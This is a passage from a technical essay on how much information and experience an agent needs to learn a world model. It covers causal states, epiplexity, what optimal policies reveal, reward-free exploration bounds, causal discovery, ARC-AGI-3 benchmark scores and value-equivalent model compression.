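We can also ask how much an agent has to remember while it interacts with its environment. Computational mechanics, which studies how processes store information, groups histories of actions and observations into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for later observations, whatever the agent does next. If there are finitely many causal states, we can draw them as a graph in which each arrow shows how an action and an observation lead from one state to the next. *Computational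 Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) defines a model built from these states, the ε-transducer, and proves that it is optimal.

If the agent can see the whole machine and knows its rules, only the present settings matter for prediction. The machine then has at most 16 causal states, which the agent can track with at most 4 bits. This measure leaves out the 74 bits needed to describe the rules that connect the states. If the agent has to learn the rules of the deterministic machine, whatever it has learned affects its predictions and so becomes part of the causal state. Once it knows all the rules, it has to remember about 78 bits, including the present settings.

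Hiding part of the machine can greatly increase the number of causal states. Suppose the agent knows the noisy machine's rules but can see only A. There are still 16 underlying states, but each observation may leave the agent with slightly different probabilities for B, C and D. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, note that the number of causal states can then be infinite. This can happen when the current hidden state and the next observation don't together determine the next hidden state.

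*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies these ideas to simulations for testing AI agents before deployment. An agent can't distinguish two simulations that give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, so the tester can use whichever needs less computation. For example, suppose the machine had a fifth component that copied A, affected nothing and was invisible to the agent. A full simulation would have 32 states, but the tester could merge each pair that differed only in the fifth component, leaving 16.

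This kind of merging is called bisimulation, and it doesn't always produce the smallest simulation. Suppose three states all lead to different predictions, but the predictions from one are an even mixture of the predictions from the other two. The tester can't merge any of them, but can remove the mixed state by sending the simulation to one of the other two at random. In other cases, the mixture that would replace a state includes negative weights. Rosas and colleagues show that a tester who accepts negative "probabilities" can always reach the smallest possible number of states. But the tester can then no longer run the simulation by drawing one state after another, and the simulation becomes very hard to interpret.

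The ε-transducer uses ordinary probabilities and is the smallest model whose state contains no information about the future beyond what the agent could have obtained from its past. Rosas and his co-authors prove that all other models of this kind reduce to it by merging states. A tester can therefore use it to identify which distinctions an agent could learn through its sensors, however the agent represents them. A smaller simulation may exist, but its states could include information that the agent cannot work out.

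### Observers with limited computation

None of these measures takes account of how long the agent needs to calculate a prediction. Finzi and colleagues propose one that does, which they call epiplexity. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + expected length of the data when encoded using P

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program, and the remaining part is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer. For the 6,400 results from the noisy machine, with a generous time limit, the epiplexity would be roughly 82 bits plus a fixed amount for the program that interprets those bits, and the time-bounded entropy would be about 12,000 bits.

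A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, so the string contains little information by the older measures. But an observer with limited time can't distinguish the string from random noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

They also tested the measure on cellular automata, which resemble our machine. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. A cell's next setting depended on its present setting and those of its two neighbours, so the rule takes only 8 bits, one for each combination of the three settings. They trained language models to predict the row 48 steps later when given a random starting row.

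With rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the result, so epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. In all three cases, an observer with enough time could get the right answer by applying the rule, which is 8 bits long, 48 times. With rule 54, the models learned extra information about patterns that helped them predict the result without doing that calculation.

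An agent in the button machine may face the same choice. If it knows the 74 bits of rules for the deterministic machine, it can predict the result of 48 presses by working through the presses one at a time. An agent that has to answer at once might need to store facts about longer sequences of presses, which could make its model far larger than 74 bits. Those facts would follow from the rules, so storing them would not add to what the agent knows about the machine.

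In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity from trained networks because they can't search through all programs. In the simpler method, the network predicts each item in the data before training on it. Its early predictions are poor, so encoding the data with them takes more bits than encoding it with the final network's predictions, and researchers add up the extra bits. For one of the machine's probabilities, the i-th observation typically takes about 0.72/i extra bits. Over N observations, this adds up to roughly ½log₂N bits, as in the MDL rule.

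The second method measures the information needed to train a student network on examples generated by a teacher network. It is more rigorous than the first, simpler method but usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first method typically gives an estimate several times larger, though the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order in Finzi and colleagues' experiments. Epiplexity is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for stating how many bits an agent knows. It also depends on the size of the dataset and the time limit, and it doesn't show whether the structure it measures is useful for a particular task.

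All these quantities describe an environment or data from it, not what a particular agent has learned. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds a second definition of epiplexity, as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. An agent that had learned nothing would score zero, even in a complicated environment. Calculating this mutual information requires a probability distribution over possible environments and access to the agent's internal state. Harwood and colleagues use a similar measure that replaces the internal state with the agent's policy.

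### What one optimal policy reveals

Consider a lamp with two buttons. The environment has two states, on and off, and four unknown probabilities, which are the chances that the lamp will be on after each button is pressed in each state. An agent scores a point whenever the lamp is on. Its best policy is to press whichever button is more likely to result in the lamp being on, given the current state.

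Suppose an observer initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for each of the four probabilities. In each state, either button is then equally likely to be the better one. The observer learns from the best policy which button is better in each of the two states, so the policy provides 2 bits. It doesn't show how much better that button is, or whether either button works well.

Harwood and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer has a uniform prior over all transition functions with n states and m actions, a policy that is optimal for one reward function provides exactly

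n log₂m bits

of information about the environment. The reward may be any function of the state, as long as it isn't the same in every state. The agent must see the state and always choose the same action in it.

For the four-button machine, this is 16 × log₂4 = 32 bits. The card that lists a button for each of the 16 states also takes 32 bits to write down, so all of it is information about the machine.

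The proof starts by counting policies. With four choices in each of 16 states, there are 4¹⁶ = 2³² possible policies, or about 4.3 billion. Each possible environment is a point in a 960-dimensional space, with one dimension for each free number in the transition function. Each policy is optimal in some region of this space. If the regions have equal volumes and don't overlap, learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to one part in 2³², which is 32 bits of information.

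Harwood and colleagues use a swapping argument to show that the volumes are equal. They start with two cards that differ only when everything is off, where the first lists button 1 and the second lists button 3. They then take any environment in which the first card is optimal and swap the effects of buttons 1 and 3 when everything is off. An agent following the second card in the new environment gets exactly the results that the first card gave in the old one. Every other card also has a counterpart that does equally well after the swap, so the second card must be optimal in the new environment.

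The same argument works for two cards that differ in several states, with a swap in each of those states. Swaps only reorder the numbers that describe an environment, so they don't change the volume of a region. Repeating the swaps restores the original environment, so each environment in the first card's region has exactly one partner in the second card's region. The two regions therefore have the same volume.

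Harwood and his co-authors then show that ties between cards are so rare that the overlaps have no volume. The difference in performance between two cards is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. A single environment in which the two cards perform differently rules out the first possibility.

We can construct such an environment by picking a state in which the two cards list different buttons. The first card's button leads from there to the state with the highest reward, and every other press, from any state, leads to a random state. The first card then earns more than the second, so the set of environments in which these two cards tie has zero volume. Since there are only finitely many pairs of cards, the set of environments in which any pair ties also has zero volume.

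The theorem covers rewards summed over a fixed number of steps, discounted over an unlimited future or averaged over the long run. For a single step, every line of the card matters because the agent might start in any state. The swapping argument also requires the score to depend only on the states the agent passes through. If pressing button 3 used more electricity than pressing button 1 and the score included a deduction for electricity use, the swap would change the score, and the two regions might no longer be equal.

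### What the prior and the uniqueness assumption do

The uniform prior represents an observer who knows the states and buttons but nothing about what the buttons do. It gives zero probability to the set of machines with this wiring, because they have only 64 free parameters and so have zero volume in a 960-dimensional space. An observer who already knew the wiring would usually learn less from the card.

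For example, suppose the agent can start in any state and scores a point if A is on after a single press. The observer knows that A depends only on A and B, so the best button must be the same in all four states that share the same A and B settings. The card therefore contains only four separate choices. If the observer thinks all the probabilities for A are equally likely, the card provides 4 × 2 = 8 bits instead of 32. The policy is the same, but an observer who knows the wiring could have predicted most of it.

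Harwood and colleagues show that the result is still exactly n log₂m for any prior, uniform or not, that stays the same when we relabel the actions separately in each state. A prior limited to the wired machines fails this condition, because swapping two buttons in only one state generally breaks the wiring. For other continuous priors, n log₂m is an upper limit, since an observer can't get more than 32 bits from learning which of 2³² cards is optimal. An observer who was already certain that button 2 was best in every state would learn nothing from the card.

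Uniqueness ensures that the agent's choice always depends on the environment. Suppose the observer knows that buttons 1 and 2 do the same thing. Whenever one is best, the other is too, so the choice between them provides no information about the machine. If the observer otherwise has no reason to favour any button, the card provides 16 × log₂3 ≈ 25 bits.

Ties are also common in deterministic machines, where two buttons may lead from the same state to the same next state. A uniform prior assigns these machines zero probability, so they don't affect the theorem. But an observer who knows that the machine is deterministic has to account for ties, because the agent's choice of button may reflect how it breaks them. If the reward is the same in every state, all the cards tie and an optimal policy reveals nothing about the machine.

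The 32 bits are a small fraction of the 2,160 to 3,190 bits needed to specify the full table to the precision that 100 visits justify. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures how much an observer learns and the second the length of a description. From the card, the observer learns which button is best in each state but very little about the probabilities behind the choice. An agent that can pursue many rewards would reveal more, but at most 32 bits per reward, and usually less because the answers overlap.

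The exact result also holds only if the policy is optimal. An observer who knows only that a policy is nearly optimal must also consider environments where another policy would do slightly better, so the observer can rule out fewer environments. Harwood and colleagues leave open how quickly the information falls as performance gets worse, and what happens when agents choose at random, remember past states or can't see the whole state.

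## Estimating how much experience it takes to learn the model

An agent learns the button machine one press at a time, so we can use the bit counts to calculate a lower bound on the number of presses it needs. After each press, the agent sees which of 16 states the machine is in, which gives it at most log₂16 = 4 bits. The lookup table for the deterministic machine takes 256 bits, so learning it takes at least 64 presses. An agent that already knows that each component has two inputs has only 74 bits to learn, which takes at least 19 presses.

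The bound for the table holds because each press fills in at most one of its 64 rows. To finish in exactly 64 presses, the agent would need a route that uses every button once in every state, and many machines have no such route. If each press started from a random state and the agent chose a random button, it would often repeat rows and would need about 300 presses on average to see them all.

The wired machine is quicker to learn because each press tests one case for every component. Each component has 16 cases, so an agent that knows the wiring needs at least 16 presses. Sixteen are enough if it can put the machine in any state. It tries each button with everything off, everything on, only A and C on, and only B and D on, which puts each wired pair in all four of its joint settings. These four states can't reveal the wiring, though, because A and C always match in them, so the agent can't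 tell which of the two a component responds to. An agent that doesn't know the wiring therefore needs more presses, in states where A and C differ.

### Noise, wasted presses and rare states

In the noisy machine, each component follows its rule 90% of the time, so its new setting provides at most 0.53 bits about the rule. A press therefore provides at most 2.1 bits, and learning the 74 bits takes at least 35 presses. An agent needs more presses to be confident of the answer. If it knows the wiring, observes every case nine times and chooses the majority result for each, it has about a 94% chance of getting all 64 rules right. That takes 144 presses, plus any it needs to get the machine back into the right states. If each component followed its rule only 51% of the time, the minimum would be about 64,000 presses.

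An agent can also waste presses. If it knows that button 4 turns everything off, it learns nothing by pressing that button again, although doing so may help it reach a state worth testing. Choosing buttons at random can be extremely slow. If a fifth component comes on only after the right ten presses in a row, each random attempt has about a one in a million chance of turning it on.

Some states are rare whatever the agent does. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state significant at level δ if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ at a given step. In their small example, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts, so no practical amount of exploration would show what happens there. Their method ignores such states, which hardly affect the agent's average score because each step earns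 between 0 and 1 point. For plans of ten presses that must come within half a point of the best, their analysis sets δ at about 1 in 6,400.

This reasoning depends on the limit of one point per step. If a rare state took away 10,000 points, an agent that had never seen it could make very bad plans.

### One known reward or any reward

When an agent estimates a probability by counting, its typical error after N observations is about 0.5/√N for a probability near one half. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. With S states and A actions, the transition function is a table with S × A rows. If each probability only has to be within ε of the truth, as in the definition of a world model, on the order of 1/ε² visits to each row are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. The whole table then takes on the order of SA/ε² visits.

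A stricter standard requires the errors in each row to add up to less than ε. Each row has S probabilities, so estimating a row takes on the order of S/ε² visits, and estimating the whole table takes on the order of S²A/ε². The standard the agent needs depends on when it learns its goal.

Suppose all 16 next states are equally likely after button 1, and the agent has observed 100 results. If it knew in advance which eight states would score a point, its estimate of the chance of scoring would typically be wrong by about 0.04, because overestimates for some states partly cancel underestimates for others. If instead an opponent picks the scoring states afterwards and chooses the ones the agent has overestimated, the errors no longer cancel, and the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.15. Reducing this error to 0.04 takes 15 times as many observations, a factor close to the number of states.

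Jin and colleagues study the second situation, which they call reward-free exploration. The agent first explores for K episodes of H steps each, without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an opponent may have designed, and has to plan from its records alone. They ask how large K must be for the agent's plan to come within ε points of the best one.

Their method has four stages:

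1. For each state and each time step, it gives the agent a temporary reward for being in that state at that step, and uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It plays policies drawn at random from this collection and records the results.
3. It estimates each transition probability from how often the transition occurred.
4. Whenever someone supplies a reward, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

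The agent can reuse the same records for any number of rewards. Jin and colleagues prove that the method needs at most order S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, and that every method needs at least order S²AH²/ε² in the worst case. For one reward known in advance, they cite a rate of SAH²/ε².

The power of H depends on whether the rules can change during an episode. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) treats the H² lower bound as applying to rules that stay the same. It proves a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε² for rules that may differ at every step, where the agent has H transition functions to learn. Earlier algorithms already achieve both rates, apart from logarithms and lower-order terms, so the leading terms are now settled.

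| When the agent learns the reward | Episodes if the rules stay the same | Episodes if the rules may differ at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | SAH²/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| After exploring, and it may be any reward | S²AH²/ε² | S²AH³/ε² |

These rates assume a reward of at most 1 per step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the lower bound as S²A/ε², with no H. The two forms agree if we cap the total reward per episode at 1, because an error of ε on that scale equals an error of Hε on the per-step scale, so the H² cancels.

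The button machine's rules stay the same, so the first column applies. With plans of ten presses and an error of half a point, the formulas give 25,600 episodes for one known reward and 409,600 for any reward. The theorems leave out constant factors and describe the hardest environments of a given size, so these figures are not forecasts. Their ratio is more informative. Preparing for any reward takes S times as many episodes as preparing for one known reward, and S is 16 here.

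Preparing for several rewards doesn't have to take that much experience. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward comes from a list fixed in advance, whose length may grow as a power of S, A and H. Ridel and Cohen show that the leading term is SAH³/ε², the same as for a single reward when the rules may change. The number of episodes grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rewards on the list, which is small for a list of this length. But a list of every way to choose which of the machine's 16 states score a point would contain 2¹⁶ rewards, and the logarithm of 2¹⁶ is proportional to 16, the number of states. This is another way to see where the extra factor of S comes from.

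The leading term can also be misleading at ordinary levels of accuracy. In the previous best result for reward-agnostic exploration, a second term of order S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε is larger than the leading one unless ε is very small, below about 1 in 262 million for the machine with H = 10 and constants ignored. Ridel and Cohen reduce the second term to S²AH⁴/ε, which makes the leading term larger once ε is below 1/160 of a point. They run one learning algorithm throughout, with changing artificial rewards, whereas earlier methods started new runs and re-estimated the transitions each time. With an error of half a point, the second term is still about 80 times the leading one, so their guarantee doesn't show that an agent could avoid the factor of 16 at that accuracy.

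### What the wiring saves

These rates treat every row of the table as a separate problem, but an agent that knows the wiring can use each press as evidence about several rows. As a rule of thumb, keeping the total error within each row below ε takes about n/ε² presses, where n is the number of free probabilities. For ε = 0.1, the full table has 960 free probabilities and takes about 96,000 presses, while the wired model has 64 and takes about 6,400. Both figures assume that the agent spreads its presses evenly.

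The reduction in experience needed is much greater for the previous section's 20-component machine. Its full table has about 4 million rows, but each component still has only 16 cases. An agent that knew the wiring of the deterministic version would see every case after about 100 presses from random states, compared with about 75 for our machine.

Usually, the agent first has to discover which variables affect which. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple procedure for this. The agent samples transitions from random states with random actions. It then tests each variable before the action against each variable after it, and draws an arrow from the earlier to the later if the two are statistically dependent. It can use the same data for every test, so the number of samples it needs grows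 only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

Weaker effects take more experience to detect. Suppose that under button 2, A is likely to come on only when both A and B were already on. In the noisy machine, A then comes on 50% of the time if it was on before and 10% of the time if it was off. About 20 presses from each starting setting of A will usually reveal the difference. If the percentages were 52% and 50%, the agent would need roughly 10,000 presses from each.

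Testing variables one at a time can also miss an arrow. Suppose A tends to come on when exactly one of A and B is on. If B is on half the time, A's chance of coming on is 50% whether or not A was on before. It is also 50% whether or not B was on, so neither looks like a cause. To find these arrows, the agent has to test A and B together. For each component, it would have six pairs to check in our machine and 190 in a machine with 20 components. Mutti and colleagues' guarantee for their procedure covers only arrows that show up between two variables, so it doesn't help with a rule like this one.

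### When the agent needs experiments

The agent doesn't need special experiments to find the direction of the arrows in the four-button machine, because causes come before their effects. Mutti and colleagues use the same argument to show that observational data are enough in their setting. The data must still be free of hidden common causes, such as the one that misled the onlooker in the store example from Bareinboim and colleagues.

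Time order doesn't help with arrows inside a single step, such as the one between the spilled coffee and the dropped mail. To learn these, the agent may need to run experiments in which it sets some variables itself. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 2005 that log₂N + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and sometimes necessary, if each experiment can set any number of them at random. If each can set only one, N − 1 experiments are enough when there are more than two variables. For 16 variables, the agent would need at most 5 experiments in the first case and 15 in the second.

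We can see where the logarithm comes from by numbering four variables 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the first experiment, the agent sets the variables whose first digit is 1, and in the second, those whose second digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the agent sets one of them and leaves the other free to respond. A third round, in which it sets nothing, shows which variables are linked.

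These counts assume no hidden common causes and no causal loops. They also assume that each experiment gives perfect data. In practice, each experiment requires setting the variables many times, and weaker effects require more repetitions.

### Carrying a model into new environments

An agent needs less new experience if it can reuse what it learned in other environments. Mutti and colleagues consider an infinite family of environments that share part of their causal structure, as different planets share laws of motion but have different gravity. The agent can sample from M of them. It must then plan for any reward in any environment in the family, including those it has never visited, without collecting more data.

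Their method finds a causal graph for each training environment, keeps only the arrows that appear in all of them, and estimates one set of probabilities for the shared graph. With enough samples, the resulting plan falls short of the best by at most ε plus

2λH³dn^(2Z+1)

Here d is the number of variables in the state, n the number of values each can take, and Z the maximum number of parents. λ measures how much the shared model can differ from the true transition function in any one environment. More training reduces ε. The second term comes from whatever is peculiar to the new environment, so only experience in that environment can reduce it.

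The number of samples grows polynomially with the quantities that describe the problem, except Z, which appears in an exponent. The result is important in theory, but the guarantee is very weak for a machine like ours. If we encode the choice of button as two yes-or-no variables, each component has four parents, and the extra term for ten presses is about 4 million times λ. Ten presses can earn at most ten points, so the guarantee is meaningful only if λ is below about 1 in 400,000.

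Exploring each environment separately may also take less experience. We find, using the paper's rates for environments without useful internal structure, that sharing what the agent learns reduces the total only if there are more than about a million environments for each one it trains on. This assumes 16 states, four actions and ten steps. The method can still be worthwhile for an infinite family of environments, and its rate is better when the variables have few parents.

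Mutti and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose sleep, study, exercise, diet and caffeine intake affected their weight and academic performance. Everyone shared some effects, but others, such as caffeine's effect on weight, occurred only in some people. With three training environments and enough samples, the method recovered the graph of shared effects exactly. The error in the shared probabilities fell towards 0.05 rather than zero, because the method assumes that the training environments' peculiarities average out, and they did not fully do so. The method also estimated the optimal value function for an unseen person with little error, so it can perform much better than its guarantee, at least in a small simulation.

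### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures how much experience AI systems need in practice. Each environment is a game on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, with several levels that become harder as they combine ideas from earlier ones. The player can use up to five keys, undo an action and select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal.

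Each frame could in principle contain 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bits, far more than the 4 bits from a press of our machine. A limit based on bits per step is therefore almost useless for estimating how many actions these games require. That number depends more on which actions the player tries, what it concludes from the results and what it already knew.

Ten members of the public tried each environment. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve all of them means that at least two people completed every level of each one on their first attempt. For each level, the benchmark takes the number of actions used by a middling successful player, such as the third best of four or five. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the score for the level is

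min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The testers stop the AI at about five times the human's number of actions to limit the cost. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so thinking doesn't lower it.

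The total includes the actions the AI takes to learn the game and the actions it takes to win. Suppose someone who knew the button machine's rules could turn everything on in 3 presses, and the typical first-time player takes 12. That player uses about 9 presses to learn the rules. An agent that takes 24 presses scores 25%, whether it uses 21 to learn and 3 to carry out an ideal plan, or 9 to learn and 15 to carry out a bad one. The Foundation separates the two kinds of action for people by comparing their first attempts with the shortest known solution, and a tester could do the same for an AI.

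Exploring more cleverly helps even without a detailed model. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it avoided many that would do nothing. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had seen, scored 6.71%. The Foundation says that both still relied on chance to find a winning combination. These scores are based on only three hidden games, so we can't compare them with results on the full benchmark.

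The best frontier model at the full release in March 2026 scored 0.50%, according to the April version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original results, in which the best score was 0.37% under rules that compared AI systems with the second-best of ten people. Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
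|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not say in its summary which harness produced this figure, but it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter runs, because it is hard to reconcile with the Standard harness's score of 62.7%.

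### How much of the score comes from learning

The large difference between Astra's two scores shows that learning the rules of a game isn't enough if the agent then forgets them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes its 7.8% score to an official set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarizing old context. That is nearly five times the official score, but the improvement in the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is only threefold, so the two scores may not come from exactly the same games.

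People disagree about which set-up is fairer. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but not software that contains knowledge of the games. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% with its memory is legitimate. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions.

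Low scores might reflect bad models of the game or difficulty reading the grid. The Foundation argues that perception isn't the limiting factor. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another it scored 0% both ways. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance. The Duke result doesn't settle the question, because the harness let the model run code on its past observations, which might have helped it see what was on the grid as well as remember it.

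A low action count may also mean that the agent had little left to learn. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it had not learned them by playing. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

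Outside researchers can usually test only on the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that works out unfamiliar environments by writing programs, uses all 25 (183 levels). The Foundation made these games easier than the private ones and doesn't accept scores on them as a measure of progress. Its official scores come from 55 private games, which makes it much harder for an AI to succeed by remembering solutions.

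Even on the private games, a high score doesn't measure how accurate the agent's model is, because an agent can win without learning rules that don't matter for the goal. The games also appear to be deterministic, since the Foundation checks that recorded sequences of actions replay faithfully. An agent may therefore need to see an effect only once, whereas the 1/ε² rates apply to probabilities that it has to estimate from repeated trials. No one changes the rules from outside during play either, so the score doesn't directly test a causal world model.

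The best evidence that Astra learns models comes from what it wrote while playing. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game state and to plan. Researchers could compare those rules with each game's source code, including in situations Astra never encountered. This would directly measure the accuracy of the learned model, and the number of actions Astra took before its rules became correct would measure how much experience it needed to learn them.

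## Choosing how much of the model to learn

An agent that can win without knowing every rule may do better not to learn them all. Suppose the agent knows the wiring of the deterministic button machine and scores a point if A is on at the end. With one press left, it needs only A's rules, which take 16 of the 64 bits. With two presses left, it also needs B's rules, because B's setting after one press affects A after the next. With three left it also needs C's rules, and with four it needs D's, so an agent that plans four presses ahead may need all 64 bits.

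The agent may also skip rules that matter only slightly. If a component is worth a hundredth of a point, a mistake about it does little harm, and the agent might earn more by using the presses needed to learn its rules elsewhere. To decide what to skip, we need to know how much harm a wrong model does and the size of the smallest model that keeps the harm below a chosen limit.

### Models that give the same values

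Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver defined in 2020 when a wrong model does no harm at all. Their definition, value equivalence, compares models by their effect on planning. A planner uses a value function V, which gives the number of points it expects to earn from each state onwards. It judges an action a in state s by looking one step ahead and calculating

r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

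Here r(s,a) is the reward for the step, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Averaging the result over the actions a policy might choose in s gives the Bellman update for that policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman update in every state for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose V is 1 when A is on and 0 otherwise. The update then depends only on the chance that A comes on, so a model that gets this chance right is value equivalent even if it predicts that B, C and D always go off. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the agent scores only by reaching a goal. The best achievable value of each square depends only on its distance from the goal, so a model can confuse two equally distant squares without changing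 any of these values.

Each extra value function rules out more models. In the four-button machine, each row of the transition function has 15 free probabilities, and each value function fixes one weighted sum of them. Fifteen sufficiently different value functions, combined with policies that try every button, therefore leave only the true transition function. Grimm and his co-authors proved that only the true model qualifies if the sets contain all policies and all value functions.

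AI systems already use models of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects a later variant, proper value equivalence, with the training of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero's model has to predict only the quantities that MuZero plans with, such as values, and doesn't have to reproduce the next board position. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that pursue different goals. Its model may predict the wrong next state as long as that state has the right value for the current goal.

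### The fewest bits for a given error

Most agents can accept some error, and rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits this can save. Suppose the agent knows the machine's wiring and has 64 rules to learn, each containing 1 bit of information, but 10% of them may be wrong on average. It could learn 80% of the rules, using about 51 bits, and guess the rest. The theoretical minimum is about 64 × (1 − 0.47) = 34 bits, where 0.47 bits is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

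In general, the rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(E;Ẽ) between the true environment E and a compressed version Ẽ whose average distortion is at most D. We can choose any measure of distortion. In the example, every wrong rule counted equally toward the 10%, but some rules matter more for planning than others.

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) therefore bases its distortion measure on value equivalence. The distortion is the square of the largest difference between the two models' Bellman updates, over all states and all the chosen policies and value functions. If a model gives A an 80% chance of coming on when the true chance is 90%, and A is worth a point, the updates differ by 0.1 and the distortion is at least 0.01. When D is zero, the compressed model must be exactly value equivalent. Adding policies or value functions to the sets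 never lowers R(D), because the compressed model must then match more updates.

### Sampling an environment and compressing it

Arumugam and Van Roy adapt a standard method called posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, a posterior-sampling agent randomly draws one complete environment, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one. It acts as if that environment were the real one, then updates its beliefs. The random draws lead it to try actions whose effects are still uncertain.

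In value-equivalent sampling, the agent compresses the environment before planning:

1. Given its current beliefs, it works out the compression that keeps the fewest bits while holding the average distortion to D.
2. It samples a complete environment from its beliefs.
3. It applies the compression to that sample, which gives a simplified environment.
4. It finds the best policy for the simplified environment.
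5. It follows that policy in the real environment for one episode and records what happens.
6. It updates its beliefs about the real environment and starts again.

The agent recalculates the compression every episode because its beliefs have changed. It keeps its beliefs about the whole environment throughout, so the method reduces what the agent tries to learn but not necessarily what it has to store.

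The calculation in the first step is the main practical difficulty. In a shorter companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy point to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which is feasible when the list of possible outputs is manageable. But even the deterministic button machine has 2²⁵⁶ possible tables, too many for an agent to go through. Arumugam and Van Roy leave how to run the method in large environments to future work.

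### What gets dropped

The main example is a "multi-resolution" environment, made of many smaller environments side by side. Each action applies to all of them at once, and the nth gives at most 1/n points per step. For example, 100 separate button machines could be wired to the same four buttons. The first gives up to 1 point per press, the tenth up to 0.1 and the hundredth up to 0.01. If each machine is deterministic and takes 74 bits to learn, learning all 100 takes 7,400 bits and learning the first ten takes 740.

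A posterior-sampling agent keeps trying to learn about all 100 machines. Every environment it samples includes a complete guess about machine 100, and the agent plans as if the guess were right. With value-equivalent sampling, raising D lets the agent leave out the details of the highest-numbered machines, since errors about them change the Bellman updates least, and if D is large enough, the agent can leave out everything.

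Arumugam and Van Roy describe the contribution of the remaining environments as negligible, but this is doubtful when rewards shrink only as 1/n. Whether an agent can ignore many small details depends on their combined effect. Machines 11 to 100 could together give up to 2.26 points per press, compared with 2.93 for the first ten, and the total would grow without limit as we added more machines. If the rewards shrank as 1/n², all the machines after the tenth could together give less than 0.1 points, however many there were.

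### What the regret bound says

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the agent's expected total regret is at most

√(Γ·K·R(D)) + 2KH√D

K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, and D the distortion limit. R(D) is the rate-distortion function for the agent's initial beliefs, measured in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The expectation is over the environments the agent initially considers possible. The agent earns between 0 and 1 point at each step.

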